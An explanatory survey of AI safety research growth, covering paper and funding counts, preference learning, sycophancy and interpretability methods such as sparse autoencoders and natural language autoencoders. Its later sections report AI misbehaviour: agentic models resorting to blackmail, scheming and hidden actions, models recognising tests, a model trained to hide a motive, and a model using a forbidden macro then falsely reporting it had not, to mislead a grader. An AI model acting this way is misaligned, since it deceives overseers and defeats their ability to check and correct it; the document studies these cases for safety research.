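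Most of the growth came from outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve did. Papers with such backing increased 30-fold, while the rest increased about 200-fold and made up about 85 per cent of the total increase. The compilers estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change these results much.

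Staff at safety organisations wrote only a minority of the papers, which helps explain why the paper count grew so much faster than the staff count. A fifth more staff each year would not normally produce twice as many papers. For the same reason, conference papers on safety would drop sharply if university researchers moved to another topic, even if every safety organisation kept working as before.

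### How far the definition moves the total

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much wider definition. It counts research on making AI systems perform their intended functions in the real world with minimal adverse side effects. This includes work on explainability, unwanted bias, and even training users. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, whereas the conference dataset has 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023.

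Most of that gap exists because ETO counts research published anywhere with an English title and abstract, while the other count covers only three conferences. Shares make a fairer comparison. Safety was about 2 per cent of all AI research by ETO's definition and just under 1 per cent of the conference papers. The growth rates differ more. ETO's total rose 312 per cent in five years, or about 33 per cent a year, while safety papers at the conferences increased 11-fold in four years.

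*Whose Safety?* limits safety to problems such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems, and counts discrimination as ethics. Silva calls these definitions the study's main design decision. Under them, safety research overtook ethics research by 2025. Developers and government institutes tend to draw the same boundary, but Silva objects to it because it leaves racial harm outside safety. Under ETO's definition, many of the same papers on biased systems would count as safety research, so it would make little sense to say that one field overtook the other.

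A broad definition also includes work that has little to do with the five subagendas, such as methods for making image classifiers more accurate on blurry photographs. A funder can learn almost nothing from the resulting total about how crowded scalable oversight is.

### Growth rates behind the total

The third dataset is a history of AI safety, also from 2026. Its compiler recorded 323 events from 2005 to June 2026 and searched arXiv for keywords for 23 lines of research. A combined search for the whole field counts each paper once. The table shows that total and the counts from two of the separate searches.

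| Papers per year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Preference learning | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 | 3.7-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 | 2.1-fold | 2.6-fold |

Subtracting the lower two rows from the first does not show how the rest of the field did. One paper can match the searches for both lower rows, and a paper about preference learning may contain none of the safety phrases in the combined search.

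Growth rates can still be compared. Interpretability grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, while preference learning grew more slowly. The total's growth also slowed, though less sharply than preference learning's, so someone who saw only the total might think the whole field was beginning to flatten.

On a logistic curve, the yearly increase starts to shrink at the inflection point. The percentage growth rate falls from the very beginning, so slower percentage growth doesn't show that a curve has passed that point. The total rose by 1,301 papers in 2024 and by 1,622 in 2025, so it was still steepening. For preference learning, the increases were 735 and 767, close enough to equal that its activity may be near an inflection point. For interpretability, they were 132 and 400.

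A total's growth rate can also rise when the growth rates of its parts stay constant. Suppose one line of research publishes 900 papers a year and grows by 10 per cent annually, while another publishes 100 and doubles each year. Together they grow by 19 per cent in the first year, 25 per cent in the second and 34 per cent in the third, because the faster-growing line makes up more of the total each year. This composition effect could be present in any of the field-wide totals.

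ETO's figures show that safety research has grown at very different rates across countries. Between 2019 and 2024, safety articles with American authors increased by 66 per cent, those with Chinese authors by 365 per cent, and those with Indian authors by 1,481 per cent. Changes in the mix of countries can also affect average citations. Articles with American authors average 48 citations and those with Indian authors 13, probably in part because more of the Indian articles are recent. If each country's average stayed the same while India's share grew, the worldwide average would drop, and safety papers would appear to be getting less attention.

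The choice of keywords can also distort the counts. The compiler's first search included the bare word "interpretability", which matched almost all of ordinary machine learning, and removing it cut the count severalfold. The preference-learning search includes "DPO" (direct preference optimization), a method that dates from 2023. Part of that year's jump from 43 papers to 275 may therefore come from a new term that made papers easier to find.

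Both 2026 datasets list 657 interpretability papers, by coincidence. The conference figure covers papers accepted over eight years, while the keyword figure covers arXiv papers from 2025 alone. Some papers are probably in both, but the match is not evidence that either count is accurate.

### Where a person or paper is filed

Many organisations and papers belong to more than one subagenda, but the staff list has only one category for each organisation, and the conference dataset has only one for each paper. McAleese counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability, where they are a third of the 122 people, although the company also works on preference learning, evaluations and scalable oversight.

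*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives some idea of how large the error could be. It sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 24 per cent were on interpretability and 39 per cent on making better use of human feedback. If Anthropic's staff were divided among topics in the same proportions, the interpretability category would fall from 122 people to about 92. Anthropic probably devotes a larger share of its work to interpretability than the three companies do on average, so the true figure may be somewhere in between.

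Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do. Delaney and colleagues point out that firms may withhold results that would help competitors or attackers, or may not bother to write them up. An error in the study's code also excluded relevant papers from its first version.

Scalable oversight is even harder to find. McAleese's list places it under "misc technical AI safety research", the largest category, with 190 of the 604 active staff. Delaney and colleagues group it with human feedback, so their count combines methods already in commercial use with proposals such as debate between models. The conference dataset gives it its own subdomain, with 164 papers, and the history of AI safety also tracks it separately.

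The amount of evaluations research also depends on which papers count as evaluations. The conference table has 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations. But red-teaming also tests what models can be made to do, and many studies of scheming and deception test how models tend to behave. Adding those two subdomains brings the total to 375 papers, nearly seven times as many. Both counts are defensible, but the broader one makes evaluations one of the largest topics instead of a minor one.

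### What the grant records leave out

The history of the field also lists 79 grants and public budgets totaling about $764 million, of which only $1.04 million went specifically to interpretability. It calculates that interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as expected from its grants, given the field's average number of papers per dollar. A funder could conclude that interpretability is severely underfunded or that it is extraordinarily productive.

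Both readings leave out what companies spend on their own staff, which never appears in a list of grants. The $1.04 million in grants, which covers every year on record, would come to $26,000 each if divided among the 40 people at Anthropic. The list also keeps venture capital separate. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million in a single round, about 48 times the grant total.

The list is also far from complete for ordinary philanthropy. The history itemizes $177 million in grants over all years from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the field's largest private funder. But Coefficient Giving's public records for 2025 alone show 226 grants, worth about $400 million, from its AI fund and a related fund for global catastrophic risks.

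The records list no funding for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million from then on, nearly all of it in two years. About two-thirds of that money is budgets for government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union that also do work other than testing models. Canada's budget covers five years and Australia's covers four, but each is recorded in full at the start, so funding appears to rise more steeply than spending will.

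The two datasets classify the British AI Security Institute differently, though both choices are sensible. McAleese counts its 50 technical staff under evaluations, where they make up half the category. The history counts the £100 million that launched the institute as field-building, a heading for general support such as training and new institutions. Dividing the history's evaluations funding by McAleese's count of evaluations staff would therefore make evaluations look much cheaper per person than they are.

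### Rising, absorbed and faded

The history classifies lines of research as rising, absorbed or faded. Interpretability, evaluations and control are rising. Preference learning has been absorbed, since it is now a routine step in building chat assistants. Value learning, an older line that tried to infer what people want, has also been absorbed. Agent foundations and early philosophical work on the long-term risks of AI have faded.

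The classes are more useful than a single field-wide trend because they separate interpretability from preference learning, two research areas with steeply rising paper counts. The count of interpretability papers still mostly measures work on a safety problem. The 1,777 papers on preference learning in 2025 include a great deal of ordinary product development, so their count is a poor measure of how much effort is going into safety.

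The evidence for the classes is uneven. Some of it comes from the list of events, which depends on what the compiler happened to record. The last event listed for reward modelling, the older name for part of preference learning, is from 2017, but papers on the subject have multiplied since. Control is classed as rising, but it has only nine conference papers in eight years.

The arXiv search finds almost nothing on agent foundations before 2024. The compiler points out that the name is recent while the research is old, so the search misses much of the earlier work. Its low counts therefore cannot show a decline from an earlier peak. The stronger evidence of decline is that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the main home of this research, turned to communications and policy in 2024. That shows that a major group left this line of research, but not whether the research had run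 out of useful problems.

Scalable oversight has no class. According to the history, its grants have outpaced its papers, and OpenAI disbanded the team most closely associated with it in May 2024. Researchers elsewhere continued some of that work in other projects, where a search for "scalable oversight" may not find it.

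## Preference learning: heavy activity after absorption into ordinary machine learning

Preference learning is the only one of the five research lines that ordinary machine learning has absorbed, a process that took about six years. How much more it can do for safety depends partly on where human judgement enters the process.

### How the training works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula, and hoped this would ease worries about AI systems pursuing the wrong objectives. Contractors compared pairs of one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

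Preference learning here means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, called demonstrations, and the model learned to imitate them.

Next, contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). This chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 88 per cent when A's score is 2 points higher.

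In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original model, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. They measure the distance as KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same answers.

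*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to learn from preferences without a separate reward model. For any reward r and penalty strength β, the best possible model π gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ e^(r/β), where π₀ is the original model's probability. Solving for r gives β log(π/π₀) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. A comparison depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so the constant cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore replaces r with β log(π/π₀) in the formula for predicting comparisons, and trains the language model itself to predict them.

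DPO matched or beat RLHF in tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, and it was much simpler to run and took less compute. But it learns from the same human comparisons, so it doesn't improve the judgments that training relies on.

### What the boom in papers measures

Developers now use RLHF, DPO or a similar method on almost every commercial language model. Before that happened, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treated reward learning as one of three main areas of AI safety, alongside robustness and interpretability. Engineering work now adds to the paper counts. For example, *PAWS* (2026) corrects a mismatch between two stages of training from preferences, and *SP3O* (2026) removes the reward model from training on people's comparisons of short segments of behaviour.

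Absorption is a kind of success, since companies pay for the research themselves and its results reach everyone who uses their products. But companies mostly want useful products, and the same research can improve usefulness and safety by very different amounts. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, for example, and they even preferred those of an InstructGPT version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The fine-tuning took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

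The safety gains were less even. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 when it was supposed to rely on a supplied text, and produced about 25 per cent less toxic output when asked to be respectful. It did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. When told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought its tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation.

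### Evidence for a ceiling

Preference learning depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, and even a confident judge can be fooled. In an early experiment, a robotic hand learned to look as if it had grasped a ball when it had not. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 and 2022 papers, described two options for work that is too hard for people to judge. Developers can give the judge AI assistance, an approach called scalable oversight, or they can train on easier tasks and hope that good behaviour carries over to harder ones.

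Reward models also have limits. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effects of optimising too strongly for a reward model's score. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The scores given by the smaller reward models kept rising, but the gold model's score rose and then fell.

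If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows d(α − β log d), where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Under the simpler method of generating many answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest, the gold score follows d(α − βd), so it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

The horizontal axis of this hump shows how hard developers optimize against a single reward model, so the hump isn't a returns curve for research. Developers can stop at the peak, or collect new comparisons and train another reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated that covering the same distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the gold score. Going from four rounds to eight would therefore raise the score only as much as going from one to two.

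*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

A curve of quality against the number of comparisons is closer to a returns curve, because a funder can buy comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model as the judge. They found that the best achievable quality grows roughly with √(min(log M, K)), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the original model. Allowing more divergence therefore stops helping once K exceeds about log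 M.

Returns to data diminish steeply. If the limit is the data, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons arrives by about 10,000. In some of the tests, logarithmic growth fits about as well, but growth in proportion to the number of comparisons or its square root fits much worse. Gao and colleagues had found almost no improvement below about 2,000 comparisons, which looks like the flat start of an S-curve. The newer curve has no such start, perhaps because its reward models were built on more capable language models.

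These experiments measure how well a model satisfies its judge, so they can't show what happens when the judge is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia studied one such error, rewarding a model for agreeing with a mistaken user (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026). They took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others.

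Shapira and colleagues' mathematical analysis of sycophancy assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more would not solve the problem. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because the fault lies in what people are asked to judge. That is a good argument against buying more of the same data, but developers can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs that would stop training from making sycophancy worse. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

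Sycophancy may also take more compute to correct in larger models. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) fine-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and recorded how much compute was needed to reduce several faults to a fixed level. The fitted trends imply that a model ten times larger needs about the same amount of compute to correct false answers, three times as much for risky attitudes and nearly eight times as much for sycophancy. A compute budget that grew in proportion to model size would therefore cover all three, but the estimate for sycophancy is too uncertain to be sure.

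### A new curve as the old one flattens

When the gains from one method level off, another method can start a new curve. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) is the best-documented case. The company's Claude 4 models had behaved well in chat, but some resorted to blackmail in tests where they acted as agents with access to tools. Nearly all the relevant safety training had used ordinary conversations. When researchers gave a smaller model a reduced version of that training, its misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off.

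According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, examples that included ethical reasoning cut the blackmail rate from 22 per cent to 3 per cent, while the same examples without the reasoning cut it only to 15 per cent. Another dataset, in which the AI advises people facing ethical dilemmas, achieved as much with 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test. The older approach could still produce the improvement with about 28 times as much data, so it looks more like a method overtaken by a more efficient one than a method that reached a hard limit.

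Anthropic also trains Claude on a constitution, a document of about 20,000 words describing the values and character it wants the model to have. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss its use in supervised and reinforcement learning. In related methods, a model judges answers against written principles, so people don't have to compare every pair. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, because written rules need not reflect annotators' preference for agreement. But the judging model can have its own biases, especially if it learned from human preferences.

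In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to identify the relevant safety rules and reason about them before answering. The following year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that training against scheming had reduced hidden actions about 30-fold but had not eliminated them. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) objects that memorising fixed rules is inflexible, because the rules differ between applications and change over time. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes some of the remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model to which this training was applied.

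Evidence also comes from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Claude models released in September and November 2025 did much better than those released in May. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time. He considers these audits the best available measure but a very imperfect one, and mentions early signs that models can tell when they are being tested. The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that the improvements had carried over to later Claude releases, though Anthropic still regarded misbehaviour by agents as an open problem.

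### Barak's four graphs

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks alignment has not plateaued. The graphs in his *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) sketch his intuitions and contain no data. He thinks capabilities are growing exponentially, while alignment is improving too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes. Alignment is still improving even though models have arguably passed the point where people can supervise them reliably and at scale. He also considers society badly unprepared, which is the subject of the last graph.

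Barak believes progress could have stalled "as RLHF runs out of steam". He thinks it continued because models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers can use some models to monitor others. This has to remain true for progress to continue. Models already understand enough about their situation that, if they began to scheme, it would be hard even to measure their alignment, let alone improve it.

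It is debatable how far models have outgrown human supervision. People can still give useful feedback on much of what models do, so some of the recent improvement may come from the old curve. Barak's condition is also hard to check. The audits Leike describes use models to judge other models, so if models began to scheme together, the main evidence of progress would become unreliable.

### Position on the three curves

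Activity in preference learning is high and may be near its inflection point, though product development accounts for much of it.

Progress on the original problem, teaching a model goals that people can recognise but not specify, is far along its growth curve, at least for ordinary conversation. Training on human approval alone looks close to its limit for agents and for work that people can't judge. Methods based on reasoning, written principles and feedback from models still seem to be on the steep part of a newer curve, though nobody has a good enough measure of alignment to say how far along they are.

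A funder concerned with safety would probably gain little from supporting another general-purpose set of comparisons or a slightly more efficient version of DPO. Returns to data diminish quickly, and companies have good commercial reasons to pay for both. Work that companies have less reason to fund is more promising, such as reducing the kinds of sycophancy that users enjoy, or independently testing whether models used as judges share the faults of the models they judge.

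## Interpretability: fast growth with methods that rise and fall inside it

Interpretability researchers have changed their main method several times in about a decade. In 2024 many of them worked on sparse autoencoders, which then did worse than much simpler techniques in several tests. The subagenda still kept growing, and in 2026 Anthropic used a newer method to investigate models before releasing them. Interpretability's position on its returns curve therefore depends heavily on which method is measured.

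### Circuits and features

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and transforms that list in a series of layers. Researchers call the numbers at each layer activations and want to know what they represent and how the model uses them.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that interpretability work began with image classifiers. Some individual neurons in these models responded to recognisable things, such as cars or wheels. The car neuron used input from the wheel neurons to detect wheels below the body of the car. Researchers call a connected group of neurons like this a circuit.

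Language models were harder to interpret because most of their neurons respond to multiple unrelated concepts. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, smaller network trained to undo this mixing. It converts an activation x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from z. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in z, and λ is the penalty for each one. Each entry in z is a feature, and each feature corresponds to one direction in the model's activations. The autoencoders in Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), *Steering LLMs?*, have about 131,000 features each, about 10 of which are active at a time.

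Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying which concepts it should find. People or another model then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, in which case those features cover 3 per cent at most.

Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the connections between features. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature. The "Texas" and "capital" features together then activate "Austin". An attribution graph maps these steps by estimating how much each feature contributed to the answer. When Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

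### Probes and written explanations

A linear probe is a far simpler tool. Researchers collect labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and fit one weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Probes take little compute to train and run, but researchers have to know what they are looking for and have examples of it.

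Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need no such examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how to train an NLA from two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to turn an activation into a written explanation, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction.

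That reward does not require the text to be readable, and in early experiments some runs degenerated into garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the text the model was reading. The reconstructions capture 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations after this initial training, and 60 to 80 per cent after the full training. The share grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

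The reconstruction results look like a returns curve, but other qualities of the explanations changed quite differently. The explanations became more informative in all five main tests, though accuracy in one rose only from 83 to 86 per cent. Their writing got worse, and false statements about the text remained common, at about the same rate throughout.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

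In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting prompts from users who intend harm. They trained probes on the activations of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B for about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of the test prompts were disguised with jailbreaks (wording that tricks a model into complying) that were absent from the training set. The researchers expected probes built on a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar prompts because such probes would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

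The opposite happened. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single feature could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also discarded relevant information. When ordinary probes used its reconstructions, their scores on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

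Sparse autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues clean their data. One feature showed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have done well just by detecting question marks. Correcting this also helped the ordinary probe, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could expose similar flaws. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until they found a strong baseline that eliminated the advantage.

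*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader comparison on two Gemma models and 500 concepts. It tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text and steer the model to include the concept in its answers. Another model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is low if any of the three is low.

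| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

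Much of the autoencoders' trouble detecting concepts came from how their features were labelled. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled examples to choose the feature for each concept, they closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the best method, though the autoencoders still did only about as well as counting words. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. Linear probes were among the best methods at detection but steered worse than the autoencoders, so the methods rank differently on the two tasks.

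Prompting's success matters less for safety than it may seem. Developers want to look inside a model partly because it might not follow instructions or report honestly, and prompting relies on the model to do both. The comparison with linear probes is more damaging, because probes also read activations.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to this benchmark in May 2026. They labelled features by matching them to the tags users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each. With labels from several forums, steering came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench*, though it remained below prompting. But that LoRA score came from a different set of concepts, and the new labels also made prompting work better, so the new concepts may be easier. The result shows that these autoencoders contain some good features that the old labels missed, but not that a typical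 feature is good.

The DeepMind study, *AxBench* and the reply all used Gemma 2 models and the same published family of autoencoders, so they share any weaknesses of that family. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, co-wrote both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. The studies that count against sparse autoencoders are therefore not fully independent, but their evidence was enough for the DeepMind team to give basic research on the method a lower priority. Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders.

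### The auditing game

A more relevant test for safety is whether interpretability can uncover a motive that a model conceals. In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise in which a red team built a flaw into a model and several blue teams tried to identify it. Amodei reports that multiple teams succeeded and that some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tried to get high scores from reward models. Researchers first trained it on documents about an invented study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. To win, an auditor has to find the common motive behind these behaviors.

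In later experiments with AI auditors, sparse autoencoders helped only when researchers had trained them on the documents about the invented study. This exposed a weakness in the interpretability results, because the autoencoders may have served mainly as an elaborate way to search the training data, which would be little use for finding a motive that no document describes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with AI auditors and with NLAs trained only on general text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors using NLAs found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing the model's training data. Auditors without NLAs found it less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

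The result also depended on which layer the researchers read. At a later layer, the explanations mentioned individual biases but not the motive that connected them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew from earlier work roughly where to look, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not. When auditors could search the part of the training data that contained the documents, searching alone worked well and the explanations added nothing.

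### Audits before release

Anthropic has also used the explanations on models it was preparing to release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but an answer left in the original language, and they searched for such examples and found them.

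In another test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the earlier calculation influenced the model's answer more than the tool's result did.

During its audit, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, after being told not to. It then added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned a grader. In other cases, the explanations suggested that models had recognised a test without saying so.

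These are selected cases from a company examining its own models with its own tool. The explanations can also be wrong. Some quote passages that appear nowhere in the text, and a false statement about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch than a made-up quotation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations are more reliable on broad themes than on details, and that true statements are more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring words.

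The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something that affects behaviour. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that it usually ended with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed about half the time.

The compute required limits how widely developers can apply the method. An NLA generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it explains, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every word of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training. A linear probe could do such monitoring with little compute if developers already know what to look for.

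### Whether reverse engineering has stalled

Nanda helped found mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. By September 2025 he had told 80,000 Hours that he was "a big convert to probes". His interviewer, Wiblin, summarised Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead.

Nanda (2025) set out his team's alternative that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It advises researchers to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and check whether they are improving on that task. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only when those fail.

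His main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in some of Anthropic's alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers edited its activations to subtract a direction associated with being tested, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They didn't need a full account of how the model worked to get this result.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are more pessimistic, calling the returns from a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent" and listing methods that disappointed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's decision, but a 2020 study found that some maps barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that a 70-billion-parameter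 model used for one task, but their account became less accurate when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute these failures to the complexity of the models. An advanced model takes up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could condense its behaviour into a paragraph. Any summary short enough to understand would leave out rare cases, where much of the danger lies. They prefer to study patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule.

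That is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation, but an auditor may only need to know whether a model has a hidden motive. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because NLA explanations miss 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations, and nobody knows whether the missing part contains anything dangerous.

In April 2025, Amodei thought the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He expected that within five to ten years, something like a brain scan for AI models would be able to diagnose most kinds of problems. He feared that AI might advance too quickly for that to help, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

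Anthropic's later results make "roughly nonexistent" hard to defend, since interpretability has helped trace a real fault to its source. They still fall far short of reliable detection. A success rate of 12 to 15 per cent on one deliberately misaligned model is encouraging for a new method, but a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

The two camps are closer in practice than their aims suggest. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) puts 30 to 60 full-time staff in Nanda's category, but also lists Amodei and the auditing game paper there. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to building up an explanation from the smallest parts, but they want more research on reading and changing activations.

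People still disagree about how to judge interpretability work that has no immediate use. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 reply, warns that if interpretability must always compete with methods that ignore a model's internals and need fewer resources, only research that wins those contests will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. It also criticises NLAs for failing on both counts, since nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given statement, and the statement may be invented. A reader of Nanda's post similarly doubted that anyone could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work in advance by its likely applications. Another reader answered that most progress comes from partial improvements.

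DeepMind's experience in 2024 supports Nanda on this point. His team spent much of the year making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. Their scores improved, but he says they learned little about whether the method would ever make a model understandable. They learned much more by comparing the autoencoders with simple probes. Such tests can still lead researchers to reject a method too early, and Smith and colleagues admit that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

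### Several positions inside one subagenda

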